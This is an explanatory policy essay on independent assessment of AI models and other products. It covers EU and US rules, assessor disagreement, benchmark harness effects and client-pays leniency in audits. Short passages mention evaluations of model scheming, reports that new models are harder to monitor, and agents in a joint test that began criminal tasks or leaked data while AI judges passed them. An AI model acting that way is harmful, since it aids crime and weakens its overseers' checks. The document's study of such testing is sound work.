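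The rules on elicitation matter most for dangerous abilities. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training. A poor effort can make a dangerous model look harmless, and scores can change a great deal with the test setup. The code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. It adds two minimum conditions:

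- The testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are studying. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, a few simple prompts are not enough.
- They must match the way customers will use the model. If the developer plans to sell it with a web browser and the ability to run code, the testers need those tools too.

Test teams also need suitable access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. They need experts in both the technology and the risk, enough computing power, and enough time. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is an example, so a developer can justify a shorter period for a simple test, and an unusual method may need longer, as a laboratory trial like Active Site's would.

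#### Outside evaluators

A signatory must also have external evaluators test the model. These evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory, and they need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security. The signatory has to report to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision to go ahead.

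The code allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, an earlier "safe reference model". The other is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still fails to appoint one, it may continue without an external evaluation but must account for the additional uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

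The public call and the testing each take 20 business days and run one after the other, so together they take at least eight weeks. If a company opens a call on Monday, 4 January 2027, it closes on 29 January. If an evaluator starts the following Monday, testing ends on 26 February, so the earliest launch is at the beginning of March. This schedule leaves no time for contracts, security checks or fixing whatever the evaluator finds. A company that starts looking for an evaluator four weeks before its launch date will probably have to delay the launch or give the evaluator too little time.

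The second exception is reasonable, since there are few qualified evaluators and a developer shouldn't have to wait forever for one. But it gives developers an incentive to offer limited access, a tight schedule or unattractive publication terms, because if evaluators decline, the developer could point to its failed search. How easily developers can do this depends on whether the AI Office looks at the terms of the call as well as the number of days it was open.

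After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and normally can't delay them from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days. This gives researchers the developer did not choose a chance to find what the first evaluation missed.

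### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include large American developers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM. Many of the others are small companies that don't make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. Meta refused to sign, and three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also missing from the list.

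A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does. CSET expected the code to be a useful guide to the depth and rigour that the authorities want from these companies too. If the AI Office does use the code that way, it will judge companies that rejected the code against it, even though signing is voluntary.

### Who decides that a method is state of the art?

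The code's definition requires methods at the forefront of the field but does not specify who identifies them. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, write that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to recognise a state-of-the-art measure, settle competing claims or decide when expectations should change. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the memo, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so this observation does not come only from outsiders.

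They argue that developers can't decide the matter alone. If the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, someone other than the providers has to validate it, and they propose the wider community of experts. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary from the think tank that co-wrote the memo, sets out three criteria:

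1. **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the method now.
2. **Proportionality.** Its benefit must justify its burden, and a more serious or uncertain risk justifies a greater burden.
3. **Verifiability.** Independent experts must be able to check the claims for it.

The biology trials show how these criteria would work. Active Site's laboratory study does well on verifiability because the researchers published their design and results. It is available in principle, since someone has done it, but few organisations have the laboratory and the months needed to repeat it. Under proportionality, the AI Office might reasonably require such a study once a year for a developer's strongest model, but not for every update. A two-day writing exercise is easier to repeat, but outsiders can't verify the result if the developer keeps the tasks and marking scheme secret for safety reasons. The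 memo allows partial disclosure in such cases.

The Future Society's proposal would let anyone submit evidence for a new evaluation method. The AI Office would assess it, with the Act's scientific panel of independent experts if necessary, and enter accepted methods in a register. The register would resemble the lists of official documents for smart-card testing, and it might share their main weakness, which is slow updating. The latest smart-card update took 22 months to become official, while METR's first time-horizon measure began to lose its usefulness in less than a year. The register would have to be revised much faster to reflect the state of the art in AI testing.

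The proposal also relies on experts agreeing. In a young field, several credible groups may each think their own method is best. The register would still help, because developers and evaluators would know which method the AI Office preferred and could argue against it.

### What the AI Office has done

The European Commission began gathering evaluators before it could enforce anything. More than 70 organisations took part in a workshop in December 2024, according to the Commission, and the workshop led to a Network of Evaluators. At a second workshop in April 2025, evaluators reviewed each other's assessments of models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that the results would inform a planned legal act on how to conduct evaluations.

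The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, request corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office now seems to expect companies to have their documentation ready.

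In November, after a series of safety incidents, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter urging the European Council, which consists mainly of the heads of EU governments, to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's requests for information followed by evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check evaluation results and computing use.

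#### Interpretations so far

Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the code. In July 2026 they discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' safety frameworks, which let a developer go ahead with a more dangerous model if a competitor has already released one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the Office's position that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is one of the few published interpretations that directly address how much risk is acceptable, but it does not define "exceptional".

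The Office has been more specific about evaluators. In June it invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) included experience of high-quality evaluations among the selection criteria. On 15 July, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the system would score them on expertise and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office describes its views as provisional.

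The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. No similar checklist exists yet for judging whether an evaluation was state of the art.

As a result, the Office has made more progress on who may test a model and who is accountable for it than on what a good test is. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define the terms the Office enforces, for example by deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but could still decide for themselves. This would help a regulator compare two developers, since similar test scores can rest on very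 different decisions about when to stop testing.

#### A practice on its way to the regulator

The AI Office's latest workshop plan shows how quickly evaluators' ideas can now reach the office. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work within a developer for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. They can examine internal models, documents and training practices that a test of the finished product would miss.

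In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised this kind of access. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) listed what evaluators wanted in return: full editorial control, several evaluation organisations at each company, and no payment that depends on the findings. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a method for one risk, scheming, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

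On 27 November, ten weeks after the Forum's letter, the European Commission's *Call for participants* cited both documents as examples of what experts might submit. The Office wants to discuss the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations at a workshop in January 2027. It particularly welcomes proposals from people who have done such evaluations or plan to soon.

It is sensible to get expertise from organisations that sell or seek evaluation work, because hardly anyone else knows what works, but it means they are supplying the first draft of the rules for that work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) already objects that the Forum's earlier standard doesn't cover evaluators' recent employment or pending job offers. The Commission has left some central questions open, including who should grade the evaluators and on what grounds a developer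 may delay or black out parts of a report.

### The United States

American rules rely more on disclosure and promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, and incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Before it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

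Under the EU code, an industry consensus counts as best practice, one level below the state of the art. California requires a developer only to describe how it incorporates such practices, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply by following it. The advantage of California's approach is that the public can read the framework, while the EU code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

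New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Neither state has written a test protocol, so both laws depend on the same informal methods as the EU's law.

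#### The White House agreements

At the federal level, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, within a system of self-regulation.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to each hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

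Each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor could check. An auditor that starts in January may therefore help decide what the standards contain, or may have to choose its own criteria. Either way, the first audits are likely to set an example for later ones.

#### Federal access before release

In June 2026, an executive order called for a separate, voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before public release. The order explicitly does not require developers to obtain a licence.

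That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

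| Rules | Required level of testing | Role of outsiders | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | At least state of the art | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | Fine, or restriction of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | Developer discloses their involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Fine |
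| White House commitments | Companies' own internal standards | External auditor | None specified |
| Federal access before release | Unpublished | The government examines the model | None on paper, but the government has used export controls |

Secrecy is partly justified here, because published details of a weapons test could help a developer train its model to pass, or help someone build the weapon. But the government could publish the general criteria without the test questions, as smart-card certifiers publish their points table but not their detailed attack descriptions. If the criteria stay secret, other evaluators can't learn from the government's decisions, and developers can only guess the required level by looking at which models the government lets through.

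CSET thought in 2025 that the European rules might spread, since training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for each market. But a developer can release the same model in the United States first and finish the European evaluation later, so its first users will have a model that has passed only the American checks.

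## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

Assessors can reach different verdicts on the same model because they apply different requirements, measure the same requirements differently, or see different evidence. An American auditor might therefore clear a model that a European evaluator objects to, without either having made a mistake.

In the wrist-fracture example, one notified body could accept software that finds 84% of fractures while another insists on 91%, although both believe the same study. OpenAI and ARC Prize likewise judged the same result by different standards in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a reasoning test run by ARC Prize, a non-profit. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on that score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6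 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but stops short of calling it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Smart-card laboratories use the same pass mark of 31 points, and the payment chip with random delays scored exactly 31. That score included 5 points because the laboratory thought only an expert could have developed the laser attack. A second laboratory that thought a proficient attacker could have developed it would give 2 points instead, and the chip would fail with 28.

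Assessors can reach different verdicts because they saw different evidence, and this is easy to overlook. The Dutch public health institute RIVM reassessed manufacturers' technical files for mesh implants on the market and found shortcomings. Some manufacturers then told RIVM that their notified bodies had audited them again and that their improved files now complied. RIVM and the notified bodies had read different versions of the files, so their verdicts don't necessarily conflict.

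The remedy depends on which of these causes the disagreement. The two laboratories already share a threshold, so introducing a common one wouldn't help them. A better test method wouldn't have changed what RIVM found in the old files.

### A fictitious hip and a fruit net

Journalists have made the best-known attempts to check notified bodies from outside. In 2012, undercover reporters for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant called the Changi TMH, modelled on a metal-on-metal hip that had already been recalled worldwide over safety concerns. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), they presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The EU then had 78 such bodies for medical devices.

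The responses that the journalists published range from sales talk to a favourable review:

- Two notified bodies in Turkey offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. A representative of another body, ITC, also pitched for the work. ITC replied that it complied with the law.
- SGS, a large certification company, talked to the reporters about "own-brand labeling", in which a company sells another maker's certified product under its own name. It defended this as part of understanding a client's needs.
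- In Seoul, reporters posing as staff of a Chinese device company discussed a European licence with an organisation that offered certification from an office block, as Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes.
- The file for the hip reported that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The design passed anyway, according to Medindia.

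The last item is the most serious, because a reviewer had the warning in writing. The others are weaker evidence than they look, because a sales department issues a quotation before any engineer or doctor has read the file. SGS made this point, saying it would have caught the problem in its technical review and refused to certify the hip. Nobody can check that, since the reporters didn't take the application that far.

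For the same reason, the investigation can't show how often notified bodies disagree. All 14 would have had to review the full file, and even then the estimate would have been rough. If the reporters had picked 14 bodies at random and exactly one had passed the hip, between 1 and 24 of the EU's 78 bodies could plausibly have been willing to pass it. The reporters also had no sound implant for comparison, so they couldn't have told a body that judged implants well from one that rejected everything.

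The Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten later prepared a file that presented the net from a bag of mandarin oranges as a mesh implant for women with pelvic prolapse, and got encouraging reactions from notified bodies. This helped to prompt the *Implant Files*, an international investigation published in 2018. Her test has the same main weakness as the hip investigation, since an encouraging reaction isn't a certificate. It also measured something slightly different from agreement, because the notified bodies could all have approved the net and all been wrong. Reviewers work largely from documents, and a well-written file can hide what anybody holding the net would notice.

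### Ordinary disagreement between notified bodies

Most disagreement between assessors is probably more routine than the scandals that stings are set up to find. In evidence for a parliamentary inquiry into implants, the BMJ and Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (2012) complained that EU law let each notified body decide how much clinical data to require, and what kind, even for the highest-risk devices. One body could ask for a trial in patients where another accepted published papers about a similar product.

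The 2017 regulation is stricter about clinical evidence, but notified bodies still report differences. In *Notified Bodies Top 5 topics*, a presentation for the MDCG, Team-NB asks for a single committee to settle disputes about a device's risk class. The class affects how closely an assessor examines the product, so two bodies that classify the same device differently will also ask for different evidence. The association also wants specific criteria for Article 61(10), which lets a maker go without clinical data if such data wouldn't be appropriate. It expects expert opinions from notified bodies to "harmonise some divergences across the EU".

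Team-NB also asks the MDCG to remove inconsistencies between its guidance documents. Two assessors could therefore both follow official guidance and still disagree. Team-NB stands to benefit from clearer criteria, which would make its members' reviews shorter and cheaper, but it is unlikely to have invented disagreements among them.

None of this shows how often assessors disagree. There seems to be no public study in which several notified bodies fully assessed the same genuine file. Such a study would be simple to design. An authority could plant known faults in some of a set of real files, send the whole set to five bodies, and compare their verdicts. But the study would be expensive, and the authority would have to keep the bodies from guessing which files were tests.

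### Six scanners and one shop

Under PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, many shops need regular automated scans of their websites from a company approved by the industry's council. In 2019, the computer scientists Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built an online shop in which they could switch 35 security faults on and off, and bought scans of it from approved companies. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and scanners certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

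The experiment is convincing because the researchers planted the faults themselves and the requirements were written down, so they knew what the scanners should have reported. The scanners' failures were therefore measurement errors. But the experiment covers only automated scans, so it doesn't show how consistently the human assessors who visit large companies judge passwords, networks and staff procedures.

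Public comparisons of laboratories evaluating the same smart card chip are equally hard to find. When two laboratories disagree, a certification body can use the points table to see which factor they rated differently. But the details of real attacks are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often laboratories disagree.

### One model, two scores

AI evaluation has much better public data on the effect of measurement, because anyone with access to a model can retest it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

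Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Each model was scored the same way in both setups. The difference was the harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains between moves.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the oldest parts. The choice of harness also affects rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, but a buyer who overlooked the difference and compared that score with Astra's 100% on the adapted harness would conclude that Astra was ahead.

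An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how far a score can move. These are its results on the games that ARC Prize has made public:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps reasoning and condenses old material | 38.3% |
| Schema, a harness with which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them | 95.4% |

The middle figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the last from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026). When a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which may account for part of their gain.

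OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings customers get, since a benchmark always measures "less visible choices" along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Both arguments are good, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled, because comparing models under identical conditions is different from measuring what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

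For a safety decision, the second question matters more. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 90% on a similar test of hacking. With a gap like Astra's, one evaluator would report a score well below the threshold and another a score far above it. The EU's code of practice points towards the higher figure, since it requires testers to match both the skill of likely attackers and the tools that customers will have. A determined attacker might try a harness like Schema, but the code doesn't require testers to do so.

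Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can also affect scores, but how much depends on the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapted harness, it scored above 96% at every effort level. An assessor who tried several effort levels with only the adapted harness might see little change and think the result was solid, without having varied the harness, which mattered most.

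### What national institutes found when they tested together

Government AI institutes have studied these problems directly. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, which its report *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. A second exercise compared tests in different languages, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

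The third exercise is the most useful here, because its organisers cared more about the methods than about the models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Institutes and public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission took part.

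#### Fraud and leaked data

In one half of the exercise, two agents each received 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a password hidden among tweets the agent was supposed to post. Human annotators marked each run pass or fail, and two other AI models judged the same runs.

Annotators who read the same record sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had done harm. For example, they differed on whether it is acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website. Some annotators also forced every run into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked unclear cases as impossible to assess. These differences in standards remained even though the institutes shared an annotation guide and discussed hard cases with each other.

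The AI judges differed from the humans more often. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with them on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. In some runs, an agent began a criminal task, then paused to ask a question. Humans failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. In another case, the judges misread the task and treated a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, although both judges were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

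On some innocent tasks, an agent could also "fail" either by leaking information or by being unable to operate the tools. An assessor who wanted to know whether the agent was safe would need to separate the two. In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up with a joint test on data leaks in ordinary use (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). They again warned that human and automated verdicts may differ because opinions about a task and its context differ.

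#### Hacking puzzles

In the other half, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect on success. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success but not the other's.

These changes were much smaller than those in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, where the setup made an enormous difference. An agent that loses one of two overlapping tools can use the other, whereas a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every move. Assessors can't assume that a setting that made no difference on one test will make none on another.

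Seah and colleagues also found that results varied a good deal by chance. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the second model was similarly inconsistent on 39. If a model solves a puzzle half of the time, two assessors who each try it once will disagree half of the time, even with identical bars, methods and evidence. Repeated attempts reduce this uncertainty, but in this exercise it hardly fell after the fifth.

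Assessors also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has an average score of 30%, but a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The average is a fair measure for a customer who wants reliable work, but the chance of at least one success better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

### How much agreement is chance?

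Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 products and agree on 80 of them. If most products pass, much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two assessors who passed most products at random would also agree most of the time.

Suppose two assessors review the same 100 products, and each passes 80 and rejects 20. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a product 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of the products, that is 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

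Statisticians express this as Cohen's kappa, which is the actual agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here it is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows how kappa changes with the pass rate when agreement stays at 80%.

| Share that each assessor passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Of the products one rejects, share the other also rejects |
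|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.38 | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 | 0% |

In the bottom row, each assessor rejects ten products, but no product is rejected by both. A company with a rejected product could take it to the other assessor and get it passed. The last column is often more informative than kappa, which can seem too low when nearly everything passes. It also directly concerns the products that an assessment is supposed to stop.

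The same correction for chance agreement makes the AI judges look worse. Human annotators in the joint exercise passed about 35% of the runs. A judge that passed the same share at random would have agreed with them about 55% of the time. The larger judge's agreement of 85% in its best language then gives a kappa of about 0.67, and its 64% in the worst gives about 0.2, which is not much better than guessing. These figures are rough because pass rates differed between languages and the judges were usually more lenient than the annotators.

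### When disagreement is useful

Some variation is useful while methods are immature. If every evaluator had used ARC Prize's standard harness, it would have taken longer to discover how much GPT-5.6 Sol could do with better memory. OpenAI and Zeng's team tried other methods and described what they had changed, and ARC Prize added a second category of results. A rule in early 2026 requiring everyone to use one method would have locked in the wrong one, at least for judging what models are capable of.

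Disagreement was useful there because the setups were public and the test was the same, so others could trace the difference to its cause. When two notified bodies disagree, nobody learns from it, because their files are confidential and each may not know that the other reached a different verdict.

Variation also becomes harder to defend once a certificate or product launch depends on the result, because a company can then look for the most lenient assessor. Evaluators can still try a new harness that might reveal a danger, but they should run an agreed method alongside it so that results stay comparable. Once a comparison shows that one method misses faults another finds, there is little reason to keep accepting the weaker one. The card industry's council, for example, could learn nothing from scanners that missed faults its own guidelines already covered.

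Team-NB has proposed a committee that would quickly publish its decisions on the risk class of medical devices in a public register. Manufacturers and other notified bodies could then see how similar products had been classified, which would make disagreements visible. The register would not cover the harder question of how good a device's clinical results have to be.

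## Does being paid by the client make assessors more lenient?

When assessors disagree, clients benefit from being able to choose between them. In most of the systems described so far, the client chooses and pays the assessor, so a strict assessor may lose business to a more lenient one. The harm from a bad product often appears years later and falls on patients or the public, who had no say in the contract. The best evidence on whether this arrangement makes assessors lenient comes from factories, car inspections and bonds.

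### The arithmetic of shopping

Suppose a maker has a bad product and can take it to five assessors, each with a 20% chance of passing it. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one passes it is about 67%.

| Assessors the maker can try | Chance that at least one passes the bad product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
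| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

No assessor in this example has lowered its requirements. Each one still rejects four out of five bad products, and an authority that inspected any one of them would find nothing unusual. The maker only needs the money and patience to keep trying assessors until one approves the product. This works because the assessors disagree. If all five used the same test and overlooked the same fault, trying more of them would leave a bad product's chance of approval at 20%.

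The wish to keep clients can also make an assessor more lenient, even unintentionally. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A ban on second opinions would stop clients from shopping for a lenient assessor, but it wouldn't help when an assessor has grown too close to a client.

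### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

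The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

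- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to those of the colleges.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors also put 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range. The clustering is suspicious because a reading slightly below the limit lets a plant pass without looking implausibly clean.

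Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the difference didn't come from honest firms joining the new system. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

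The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of client payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat measurements. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would skip some of it.

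Gujarat's auditors also had very little supervision before the experiment, and the regulator thought so poorly of their reports that it barely reviewed them. Authorities watch European notified bodies more closely, so the size of the effect may be different there. Researchers could measure the effect in Gujarat because each pollutant had a numerical limit and a second team could repeat the reading. To do the same with a medical device file, they would first have to agree on the right verdict.

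### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines car emissions testing in New York State, where the assessors are private garages licensed by the state. They compete for customers but can't compete on price, because the state fixes the testing fee. A garage that passes a car that pollutes too much earns no extra fee, but it may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars on repairs.

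The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. After allowing for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass in every 1,100 tests.

Busy areas might simply have better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for places where the pattern should disappear if customer pressure caused it:

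- **Fleet garages.** Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.
- **Newer cars.** Cheating was harder on cars from 2001 onwards because the test rules were tighter. Competition affected the results of older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners are less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there are alternatives nearby, and competition didn't raise the pass rates of these cars.

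New garages, which need customers most, responded more strongly to competition than established ones. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show cause and effect, since garages choose where to open. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that accounts for all of these patterns.

However, the effect is small. The researchers estimate that competition from garages within two blocks led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years. They cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that garages pass between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail. At those rates, New York garages would have wrongly passed at least 490,000 cars, and nearby competition would account for less than a tenth of them. The true effect of competition is larger, because drivers can go further than two blocks, but even a garage with no rival nearby has reasons to please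 its customers.

### Credit ratings

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. A better rating lowers the interest they pay, so they want a high rating, while investors want an accurate one.

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P made the switch, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

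Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the same change and found that agencies paid by companies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. He argues that companies share more private information with agencies they have contracts with. The agencies' optimism may therefore be justified. This is the best argument for letting clients pay, and it applies to any assessor that depends on what the client is willing to show.

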